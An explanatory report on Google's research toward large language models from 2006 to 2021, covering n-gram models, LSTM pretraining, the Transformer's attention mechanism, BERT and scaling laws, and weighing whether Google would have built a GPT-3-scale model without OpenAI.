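# Google's own path to large language models, 2017–2021, and whether it led to GPT-3 without OpenAI

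## What would it mean for Google to have reached GPT-3 on its own?

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, described in a paper in May 2020. It could answer questions, translate and do simple arithmetic after seeing a handful of examples, with no special training for these tasks. Much of its technology came from Google, whose researchers published the Transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, in 2017. Over the next four years, they built BERT, T5, Meena, GShard, Switch Transformer and LaMDA, along with Mesh-TensorFlow, a software system for training models too large for one chip. Yet OpenAI got to GPT-3 first. Google may have been on its way to such a model regardless, or it may have needed OpenAI to show that building one was worthwhile. Because this question is about events that did not happen, it has to be stated carefully.

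"Google" here covers several groups, which had no single plan for language models to compare with OpenAI's. Google Brain, which began in 2011, was the company's in-house team for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and left to run largely on its own until it merged with Brain in 2023. Brain did most of the work listed above. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the Transformer paper, came from Google Brain, Google Research and the University of Toronto. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) came from another group, Google AI Language.

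### Language models, and the three GPTs

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. The pieces are tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. An autoregressive model works from left to right, predicting each token from those before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

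The model writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A neural network computes the probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Training changes the parameters step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is e raised to the power of the model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect model would score 1. Scores can be compared only if they come from the same text, split into tokens the same way.

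OpenAI's first GPT, of June 2018, had 117 million parameters. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes how they trained it. They first pretrained it to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books, which OpenAI reported at the time took a month on eight graphics processors. They then fine-tuned it, which meant training it further on labelled examples of a particular task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks.

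GPT-2 followed in February 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four sizes of much the same network, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web documents. They did not fine-tune the models. To test question answering, for instance, they gave the model a document and a question and took whatever it wrote next as the answer. On tasks like translation and summarising, the results were well short of specialised systems, but they improved with size. Plain prediction also improved with size. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, perplexity fell from 65.9 for the smallest model to 35.8 for the largest.

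*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which kept the GPT-2 design nearly unchanged but was over a hundred times larger. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. It drew attention for few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input without changing its parameters. Someone with a new task no longer had to collect thousands of labelled examples first. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with them, while Google's T5, fine-tuned for the task, got 50.1%. On Natural Questions, a similar test, the fine-tuned T5 stayed ahead, 34.5% to 29.9%.

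### Size and cost

A short rule gives the cost of training such a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive it by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to see how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. Hence:

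training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues put at under a tenth of the total for models like these. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 took roughly 3,800 times as much computation as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

The factor of 6 applies only when every token passes through the whole network. T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each token passes through only one of them, so the factor drops to about 3. The formula overstates training compute even more for sparse models if it counts all their parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts, the sparse design that matters most in Google's case, sends each token to only a few of its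 many sub-networks, so only the active parameters should count. A sparse model with a trillion parameters can take less compute to train than a dense one with a hundred billion. GPT-3 counts as dense, although in some of its layers a token draws only on nearby tokens, a pattern engineers also call "sparse".

The table gives the largest version of each system and the date when its makers first published or announced it.

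| Date | Google | OpenAI | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | | 213 million |
| June 2018 | | GPT-1 | 117 million |
| October 2018 | BERT | | 340 million |
| November 2018 | Mesh-TensorFlow | | 5 billion |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | | 11 billion |
| January 2020 | Meena | | 2.6 billion |
| May 2020 | | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| June 2020 | GShard | | 600 billion (sparse) |
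| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | | 1.6 trillion (sparse) |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | | 137 billion |

Until May 2020, Google's largest model was always bigger than OpenAI's. GPT-3 then came out with sixteen times as many parameters as T5. Google's next two entries have even more parameters, but they are sparse models, so their parameter counts are not comparable with GPT-3's.

### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

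OpenAI had a reason to expect the jump in size to be worthwhile. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or computation grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that when data and computation are plentiful, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. The gains are small but very regular. Doubling a model's size cuts its loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take a model about nine thousand times larger. The same fits imply that ten times the computation is best used to train a model about five times larger on not quite twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the building of models as large as GPT-3 to this result.

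Nothing guarantees that such a curve continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental settings. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their curves must flatten eventually. GPT-3 was in part a test of how soon they would, and Brown and colleagues found almost no departure from the trend as computation increased another hundredfold. But DeepMind researchers revised the advice on how to split the computing budget in 2022, favouring more data and smaller models.

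The scaling hypothesis holds that making simple models much larger, with more data and computation, is enough to yield broad new abilities. This is a bolder claim than a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss but not whether it will be able to do arithmetic or pick up a task from ten examples. One could accept every curve in the OpenAI papers and still think a giant language model a poor use of money. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who became one of the hypothesis's best-known advocates, argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that nothing in GPT-3's raw scores on tests like the Penn Treebank would lead a reader to expect what it could write.

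Branwen also admits expecting the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, partly because of how T5 and Meena performed. This weakens the case that Google's models were steps towards GPT-3, because a well-informed outsider who wanted scaling to work took them as signs that it was reaching its limits. Others had drawn the same lesson from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues cite critics who saw that doubling model size improved results there by only 1.5% and concluded that scaling up by further orders of magnitude was not the way forward.

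### Three separate questions

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense model that learns to predict text autoregressively and takes at least 10^23 FLOP to train. These criteria can be applied without judging how clever a model is. This report uses "GPT-scale model" for a model that meets them and was trained on general text. GPT-3 took about three times the required compute, while the next largest model in its family, with 13 billion parameters, took only 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. GShard and Switch Transformer don't qualify because they are sparse, and BERT doesn't because it does not predict text from left to right. Meena is excluded because Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained it on conversations from public social media (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020).

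The threshold is a rough proxy, because a developer can waste computation or use it to train a small model on an enormous amount of text. The European Union now uses the same 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for "general-purpose" AI models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines describes that amount as typical of models with one billion parameters. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, such a model would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach it, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3. Exceeding the threshold was still unusual in May 2020, but by the time the guidelines came out in 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

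To build a GPT-scale model, Google needed chips, software, text and engineers. Cottier judges that Google and DeepMind had all of these well within reach, but were held back because they did not see how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size.

A laboratory can have the chips to train a model like GPT-3 and still not do it, so whether Google would have chosen to is a separate question. Cottier estimates that the computation for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, or about $49 million with trial runs included, though both estimates have wide margins of error. A laboratory had to commit sums of that order to a single model before few-shot prompting had shown much promise.

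The third question is whether Google would have released the model. A lab can train a model months before releasing it in full, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but held back the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one only on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). If Google had built a GPT-scale model and kept it internal, that would have settled the first two questions but changed little for anyone outside. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than any other factor to speed up the building of similar models elsewhere.

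### Why dates cannot settle it

From 2018 on, Google and OpenAI were each working from the other's papers, so the table's progression from the Transformer in 2017 to an 11-billion-parameter Google model in 2019 doesn't show that Google would have reached GPT-3 on its own. GPT-1 is a Transformer, and its paper names earlier work by Google researchers Andrew Dai and Quoc Le among the closest to its own. Four months later, Devlin and colleagues at Google presented BERT as a departure from GPT-1 because it looks at the text on both sides of a word. OpenAI then made the second-smallest GPT-2 the same size as the largest BERT. The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, lists Google's T5 among the increases in model size that led them to try a far larger model.

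A Google model from 2019 or 2020 may show where Google was going anyway, or it may show Google reacting to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Publishing before a rival shows only that Google didn't copy that rival's later model, and publishing afterward doesn't prove copying, since a large project can be well under way before a rival publishes. Google's work before GPT-1 appeared in June 2018 is clearer evidence, because it can't have been a reaction to GPT. For later projects, the reasons researchers gave and the work they had already started are better evidence than the order of publication.

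The answer also depends on how much of OpenAI's work we assume never happened. If only GPT-3 is missing, Google in 2020 can still study GPT-2 and the scaling-law paper. Cottier removes both the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers but keeps GPT-1 and GPT-2, and guesses that some other developer would have made one of the two discoveries within about six months. If GPT-1 and GPT-2 are missing too, Google in 2018 has its own Transformer and pretraining experiments, but no rival making autoregressive models larger every year.

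## What had Google built before OpenAI's first GPT?

Google had been building large language models for over a decade by the time GPT-1 came out in June 2018. The early ones had no neural network in them. They were n-gram models, which are tables of how often each short sequence of words occurs in a body of text. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, announced that Google would release such counts for just over a trillion words of public web pages. A model turns the counts into probabilities by division:

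p(initial | serve as the) = count(serve as the initial) / count(serve as the)

"Serve as the initial" occurs 5,331 times in Google's data and "serve as the incoming" occurs 92 times, so the model gives "initial" about 58 times the probability of "incoming" after the words "serve as the".

Most possible word sequences never occur in the data. Google's data had 13.6 million distinct words, which could form about 5 × 10^35 different five-word sequences, but only 1.2 billion of these appeared 40 times or more. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) introduced a crude remedy called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence has no count, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and applies a penalty. *Goldfish* (2024), which uses the method as a baseline, multiplies the shorter sequence's probability by 0.4. Stupid Backoff let Brants and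 colleagues build models from up to 2 trillion tokens, containing up to 300 billion n-grams. As they added data, the results came close to those of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful way of handling rare sequences that takes more computation.

Jeff Dean, who co-wrote the 2007 paper and is now Google's chief scientist, described the project in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Google's translation team had won a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence. For every word, it fetched about 100,000 entries from disk. Dean spent two or three months compressing the table of five-word sequences until it fitted into the memory of 200 machines. This cut the translation time to about a tenth of a second. Google then used its language models for other tasks, such as suggesting how to complete what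 someone was typing.

Noam Shazeer, a Google engineer since 2000 who later co-invented the Transformer, answered "Not really" when the host asked whether they had thought at the time that a model looking back a hundred or a thousand words, instead of five, would amount to intelligence. Shazeer had never expected n-gram models to become artificial intelligence, and recalled that many people were then excited about Bayesian networks, a different technique. Shazeer was speaking 18 years later, but people rarely understate their own foresight, and the limits of n-gram models support this account. Long sequences almost never repeat word for word, and a count for "the dog barked" doesn't help with "the puppy barked". *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an n-gram model with no limit on sequence length, built from 5 trillion tokens. The model picks the right next token 47% of the time, and the paper presents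 it as a complement to neural networks.

### Pretraining before the Transformer

A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the network can apply what it has learned about "dog" to "puppy". Before 2017, the usual network for text was a recurrent one, which reads one token at a time and uses each to update a running summary called the hidden state. Google's researchers mostly used a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has extra machinery for retaining information over many steps.

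In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) used language modelling to prepare LSTMs for classifying documents, for instance judging whether a film review was favourable. Training from random starting values tended to break down on long texts, so they first trained the network on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or, as an autoencoder, to read a whole document and then reproduce it. They then trained it on the labelled examples, starting from the resulting parameters.

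An LSTM without pretraining misclassified 13.5% of the test reviews from the film site IMDB. Pretraining on next-word prediction cut the error to 7.64% according to Dai and Le's table of results, though their text gives 8.98%. Pretraining as an autoencoder cut it to 7.24%, just ahead of the previous best of 7.42%. Pretraining the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews also lowered the error on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, another film site, from 20.3% to 16.7%. Dai and Le pointed out that unlabelled text is far cheaper than labelled text, so pretraining was a practical way to make up for a shortage of labels.

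GPT-1 used the same two stages two and a half years later. But Dai and Le pretrained a separate network for each task, on text from that task or a closely related source, and they preferred the autoencoder to next-word prediction. Next-word prediction did marginally better than the autoencoder at sorting newsgroup posts, but on Rotten Tomatoes, without the extra reviews, an LSTM pretrained this way did slightly worse than one with no pretraining. Dai and Le suggested that predicting the next word is a short-term goal that teaches a network only enough to guess the next few words, whereas OpenAI's GPT models depend on it teaching more than that.

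Google researchers applied the idea to translation a year later in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016). They noticed that the decoder of a translation network, without the encoder, is essentially a language model. They trained one language model on text in the source language and another on text in the target language, then used the first to set the encoder's starting parameters and the second to set the decoder's.

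### A billion parameters in 2016

Meanwhile, a group at Google Brain was trying to improve language models for their own sake. It tested them on a public collection of about 800 million words, which Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues had assembled, mostly at Google, and described in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). The table shows how *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) improved on earlier results with larger LSTMs. "Units" means the size of the LSTM's internal memory.

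| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word n-gram model (2013) | 1.76 billion | 67.6 |
| Best earlier single model | 20 billion | 51.3 |
| LSTM, 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units | 3.3 billion | 32.2 |
| Two-layer LSTM, 8,192 units per layer | 1.8 billion | 30.6 |
| The same, computing word vectors from spelling | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |

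By averaging the predictions of many models, they also lowered the record for such combinations from 41.0 to 23.7.

The best single model had nearly nine times as many parameters as GPT-1, but this comparison makes it look more advanced than it was. About 820 million of its parameters are in the final layer, which stores a separate vector for each of the 793,471 words in the vocabulary. The benchmark's sentences are also shuffled, so a model trained on them doesn't learn to follow a subject from one sentence to the next.

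Under the heading "Size Matters", Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that their best models were the largest they could fit into a graphics processor's memory. They wrote that a very good model of human language "will require large models, and thus large amounts of data". This comes close to a statement of the scaling hypothesis by Google researchers, four years before GPT-3. But it promises less, since they valued better language models mainly for improving speech recognition, translation and summarising. They also hoped other researchers would work on "reasonably sized datasets".

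Shazeer, one of the co-authors, later described larger hopes. In the slides for *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) dates getting "hooked on language modeling" to 2015 and calls it the "Best Problem Ever". Shazeer's reasons are that the problem is simple to state, the web supplies almost unlimited training data, and it is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that predicted text well enough could do nearly anything. Shazeer gave the same reasons in The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview from after GPT-3, and added that a picture may be worth a thousand words but takes up a million times as much data, so a given amount of computation goes further on language. All these statements date from after large language models had succeeded, so the 2016 paper is better evidence that someone at Google thought along these lines early, though its claims are much more modest.

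### How the Transformer works

Recurrent networks made poor use of the available hardware. An LSTM can't process the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth, because it needs the hidden state from that step. Graphics processors and Google's own chips get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once. Shazeer told The Batch that when a network multiplies just one vector by a matrix of parameters, it spends 99% of the time fetching the matrix from memory.

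Attention was already in use as an addition to recurrent networks. It allows a network to draw directly on any earlier part of the text instead of relying on what the hidden state has retained. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google Research proposed using attention alone, and Shazeer remembers overhearing colleagues discuss the idea in a hallway and joining in. In the design that Vaswani and colleagues published in June 2017, attention works as follows:

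1. The network turns each token into a vector, which has 512 numbers in the smaller of the two main versions.
2. It multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned parameters, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful to this token, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is the information itself.
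3. To update a token, the network compares its query with the key of every token, including its own. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A high total, or score, means a good match.
4. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the query. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. This produces positive weights that add up to 1.
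5. The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights.

If the queries, keys and values of all the tokens are the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d) V

Here K^T is K with its rows turned into columns, so QK^T is a square table of every query's score against every key.

In an example with made-up numbers, the text is "the dog barked", d = 4, and the query for "barked" is (0, 2, 0, 2).

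| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (4, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The first number of the output is 0.090 × 4 + 0.665 × 0 + 0.245 × 2 = 0.85, and the second is 3.15. The output for "barked" is (0.85, 3.15), which comes mostly from the value of "dog". The vector for "barked" now contains information about what barked, which later layers can use.

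Without the division by √d, "dog" would have received a weight of 0.867 instead of 0.665. The effect is much stronger with longer vectors. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the undivided scores have a standard deviation of √64 = 8, and softmax would often give almost all the weight to one token. Small changes to the parameters would then make hardly any difference to the output, so training would have little information about how to adjust them.

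A single set of weights also blurs different kinds of relationship between words. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned matrices. The network joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. In a trained model, the researchers found heads that linked the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", and two that seemed to link "its" to the word it referred to.

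Nothing so far depends on word order, so if "the" and "dog" swapped places in the example, "barked" would get the same output. The network therefore adds to each token a vector that depends only on the token's position and is made of sines and cosines with different wavelengths. Counting positions from 0, the first two numbers in this vector are (0, 1) for the first token, (0.84, 0.54) for the second and (0.91, −0.42) for the third. Each later pair of numbers changes more slowly from one position to the next. Vaswani and colleagues also tried position vectors that the network learned, with nearly identical results.

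After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token's vector separately. Attention and this network make up one layer of the Transformer's encoder, which has six layers. The decoder also has six, each with a second attention step that takes its keys and values from the encoder's output so that the translation can draw on the original sentence.

The decoder must predict each word without using that word or any later one, so the network replaces the scores for later tokens with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the example, the calculation for "dog" can use "the" and "dog" but not "barked". Because the full text is available during training, a decoder can compute all nine scores in one matrix multiplication and predict what follows "the", "the dog" and "the dog barked" in the same pass. A recurrent network needs three steps for this, and a thousand steps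 for a thousand tokens.

One drawback is that the table of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times longer needs a hundred times as many scores. The speed advantage also applies only to training, because a Transformer that is writing text still has to produce each token before it can start on the next.

### Built for translation

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation from English, using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches human translations. The larger version scored 28.4 for German, more than 2 points above the best earlier system. It scored 41.8 for French, a record for a single model, though the paper gives 41.0 in another passage. Training it took 3.5 days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors. A smaller version, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train and still beat all earlier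 systems at German.

The larger version took an estimated 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took more than 13,000 times as much.

"Attention Is All You Need" aimed for better translation with less computation. The training data were pairs of sentences, about 4.5 million for German and 36 million for French. The only other task in the paper was working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, which the Transformer did well with little adjustment. Vaswani and colleagues found that larger versions translated better, but their largest had only 213 million parameters. For future work they listed images, audio, video and ways of handling very long inputs, but not pretraining on unlabelled text. They also wanted to make generation "less sequential", a direction that GPT-3 did not follow.

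### A decoder on its own

Within seven months, Google Brain had a Transformer with the same basic layout as GPT. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the article's cited sources and Google search results. The co-authors included Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, two of the Transformer's inventors. The team had almost 1.9 million articles for training, but the search results for a typical article came to some 49,000 words, far too many for the network to read. A simple program therefore ranked the paragraphs by how well they matched the article's title, and the network received only the first few hundred or few thousand tokens of the ranked text.

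The ordinary Transformer did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of input and failed to learn with 2,000. So Liu and colleagues removed the encoder, which nearly halved the number of parameters. They suspected that the encoder and decoder had both been learning the same facts about English. They joined the source text and the article into one long sequence, with a special token in between, and trained the decoder on all of it "as a standard language model". To generate an article, they gave the model the source text and let it continue.

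With 500 tokens of input, the decoder-only model had a loss of 2.60, slightly worse than the full Transformer's 2.47. Its advantage was that it kept improving with longer inputs, reaching 2.22 at 4,000 tokens, where the graphics processors ran out of memory. Liu and colleagues then saved memory by confining some layers to blocks of 256 tokens and shortening the list of keys and values in others. With these changes, and a version of the mixture-of-experts layer that Shazeer and others had published in 2017, the loss fell to 1.90. That is a perplexity of under 7, compared with about 12 for the full Transformer. Human judges rated the best model's writing 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5 on qualities such as grammar and coherence, and an LSTM's 2.1 to 3.4.

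Two side results look more significant now than they did then. Liu and colleagues trained one version to write whole articles, up to 4,000 tokens long, from a title alone. Given "Wings Over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, it produced more or less fluent but entirely false text, describing a hit music album in one attempt and a 1965 event co-hosted by Mel Brooks in another. They also noticed that models had learned to write people's names in Hindi, Ukrainian and other languages, often correctly, although nobody had set them this task. They called this an unexpected side-effect and did not test it systematically. A year later, OpenAI set out to measure abilities of this kind, picked up from predicting text, in GPT-2.

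By early 2018, Google had not pretrained such a decoder on general text and then transferred it to many different tasks. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to write Wikipedia articles and evaluated it on that task, but did not fine-tune it to answer questions or classify reviews. Dai and Le had shown that pretraining carries over to another task, but they used LSTMs and pretrained mostly on text similar to that of the task itself. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two lines of work in GPT-1.

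A lack of computing power can't explain why Google didn't do this first. Jozefowicz and colleagues had trained their best LSTM for three weeks on 32 graphics processors. At the speed Vaswani and colleagues assume for that type of chip, the training took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, more than twice what GPT-1 took.

It seems more likely that few people at Google expected the step to pay off so well. Shazeer's later talk includes a 2018 slide recommending generative pretraining followed by fine-tuning on many tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-1 paper as the reference. Shazeer also told The Batch about being "very pleasantly surprised" by how well Transformers transfer to new tasks. If that surprised someone who had considered language modelling the best problem in the field since 2015, it can't have been obvious to Google as a whole, even though Google had already published all the parts.

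## What were BERT and T5 built to do?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Devlin and colleagues published in October 2018, followed GPT-1's plan of pretraining a Transformer and then fine-tuning it for many different tasks. OpenAI had kept only the Transformer's decoder, as Liu and colleagues had at Google Brain. BERT instead used only the encoder, in which every token can draw on the whole text, including the words after it.

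BERT's developers wanted a better model for tasks in which the whole text is available from the start, such as classifying a review or finding the answer to a question in a passage. They argued that reading from left to right throws away information in these tasks. Suppose the second word of "the dog barked" is missing. A left-to-right model can use only "the" to predict it, while an encoder like BERT can also use "barked", which makes "dog" much more likely.

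An encoder can't learn from ordinary next-word prediction, though, because all its tokens exchange information. If it had to predict "dog", traces of the word would reach the neighbouring tokens' vectors in the first layer, and the network could copy the answer from them in the second. So Devlin and colleagues hid some of the words and trained the network to restore them, a method known as masked language modelling.

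### Filling in blanks

Their own example is the sentence "my dog is hairy". Training on it goes like this:

1. A program picks 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. Suppose it picks "hairy".
2. In 80% of cases, the program replaces the word with a special mask token, so the input becomes "my dog is ____". In 10% it substitutes a random word, which might give "my dog is apple". In the other 10% it leaves "hairy" where it is.
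3. The encoder turns the four tokens into four vectors, each of which draws on the whole sentence.
4. From the fourth vector, an output layer computes a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If "hairy" gets a probability of 0.05 (a made-up figure), the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The other three positions don't count towards the loss.

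In a text of 512 tokens, the longest BERT can take, the program picks about 77. It masks about 61 of them, replaces 8 with random tokens and leaves 8 unchanged.

The random and unchanged words are there because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning, and a network that had learned to pay attention only to that token might do badly without it. Since any ordinary word could be wrong, the network has to keep a useful representation of every token. When Devlin and colleagues masked all the chosen words instead, accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (84.3% instead of 84.2%). Masking them all did lower the score, from 94.9 to 94.0, when they used BERT's vectors to find names in text without fine-tuning the network.

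BERT also learned a second task, next-sentence prediction, which was meant to prepare it for tasks that compare two texts, such as a question and a possible answer. Each training input contained two stretches of text, and BERT had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. Half the time it did, as "he bought a gallon of milk" might follow "the man went to the store". Otherwise the second came from elsewhere in the data and might be, for example, a sentence about penguins. BERT ended up right 97% to 98% of the time.

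The smaller BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1, and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million. Both were trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Pretraining took four days for each model on TPUs, the chips Google designs for neural networks, with 16 chips for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. Fine-tuning took far less computing, and anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce the paper's results in at most an hour on one TPU unit rented from Google.

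The main test was GLUE, a collection of tasks such as spotting paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. GPT-1 averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger one 82.1. The larger model gained most where labelled examples were scarce. On one task with only 2,500 examples, it scored 70.1 and GPT-1 scored 56.0.

### Masking against left-to-right training

BERT was trained on four times as much text as GPT-1, so these scores alone don't show that masking was the better method. To test this, Devlin and colleagues trained another network of the smaller size on BERT's data, but had it predict words from left to right. The table compares its scores after fine-tuning with those of a masked model, both trained without next-sentence prediction. SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and its score measures how much the chosen words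 overlap with the correct ones. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Masked | Left-to-right |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? (QNLI) | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Is a film review favourable? (SST-2) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

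The masked model beat the left-to-right model on all five tasks, but by less than two points on three of them. The gap on SQuAD was large partly because the task required marking the first and last words of the answer within the passage, so the left-to-right model had to judge each word before reading the words after it. Adding a small bidirectional LSTM raised that model's SQuAD score to 84.9. GPT-2 later avoided the problem by writing its answers after reading the whole passage.

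Masking also has a drawback: the network learns from only 15% of the tokens on each pass, while a left-to-right model learns from nearly all of them. Devlin and colleagues found that the masked model improved slightly more slowly, but its accuracy on MNLI overtook the left-to-right model's almost immediately. Their models had 110 million parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* cites recent evidence that left-to-right models, converted into encoders, often beat traditional encoders at representing text, though more parameters and more data may be part of the reason.

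The BERT paper also contains an early argument for larger models. Devlin and colleagues trained six versions with 3 to 24 layers, and accuracy rose with size on all the tasks they reported. On MRPC, which has only 3,600 training examples, it rose from 79.8% to 87.8%. They believed they were the first to show convincingly that "extreme model sizes" help even on very small tasks, if the model has had enough pretraining.

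### A model for reading, put to work in Search

To classify a text, BERT reads it with one extra token at the front, and a small output layer turns that token's final vector into a label. To find an answer in a passage, BERT uses two learned vectors, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. It multiplies each word's vector by these two to get a start score and an end score, then picks the stretch of text whose first word's start score and last word's end score have the highest sum. This takes a single pass through the network. BERT's best SQuAD score was 93.2, compared with an estimated 91.2 for people, but it required combining seven networks and extra training on trivia questions.

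The same design makes BERT poorly suited to generating text. When two neighbouring words are missing, as in "she moved to ____ ____", it predicts each one independently, so it could produce "Los York". Nor can its separate predictions be multiplied to give the probability of a whole text, as a left-to-right model's can. Generating text by repeatedly adding a blank at the end and filling it is possible, but differs from BERT's training, in which most of the surrounding text was visible, usually on both sides. It also requires the network to redo its calculation for every new word, because each addition changes the vectors of all the earlier words.

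A search engine can rank pages without generating text. Engineers can give BERT a query and a passage, and train its output layer to produce a relevance score. In October 2019, a year after the BERT paper, Google announced in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that BERT would help to rank results for one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google also used it for featured snippets, the short extracts that appear above the other results. In one example, "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", Google's earlier systems had missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for US citizens travelling to Brazil. Some of the new models needed so much computing power that Google ran them on TPUs, the first time it had used those chips to serve search results. BERT still made mistakes. For "what state is south of Nebraska", its best guess was a community called South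 Nebraska.

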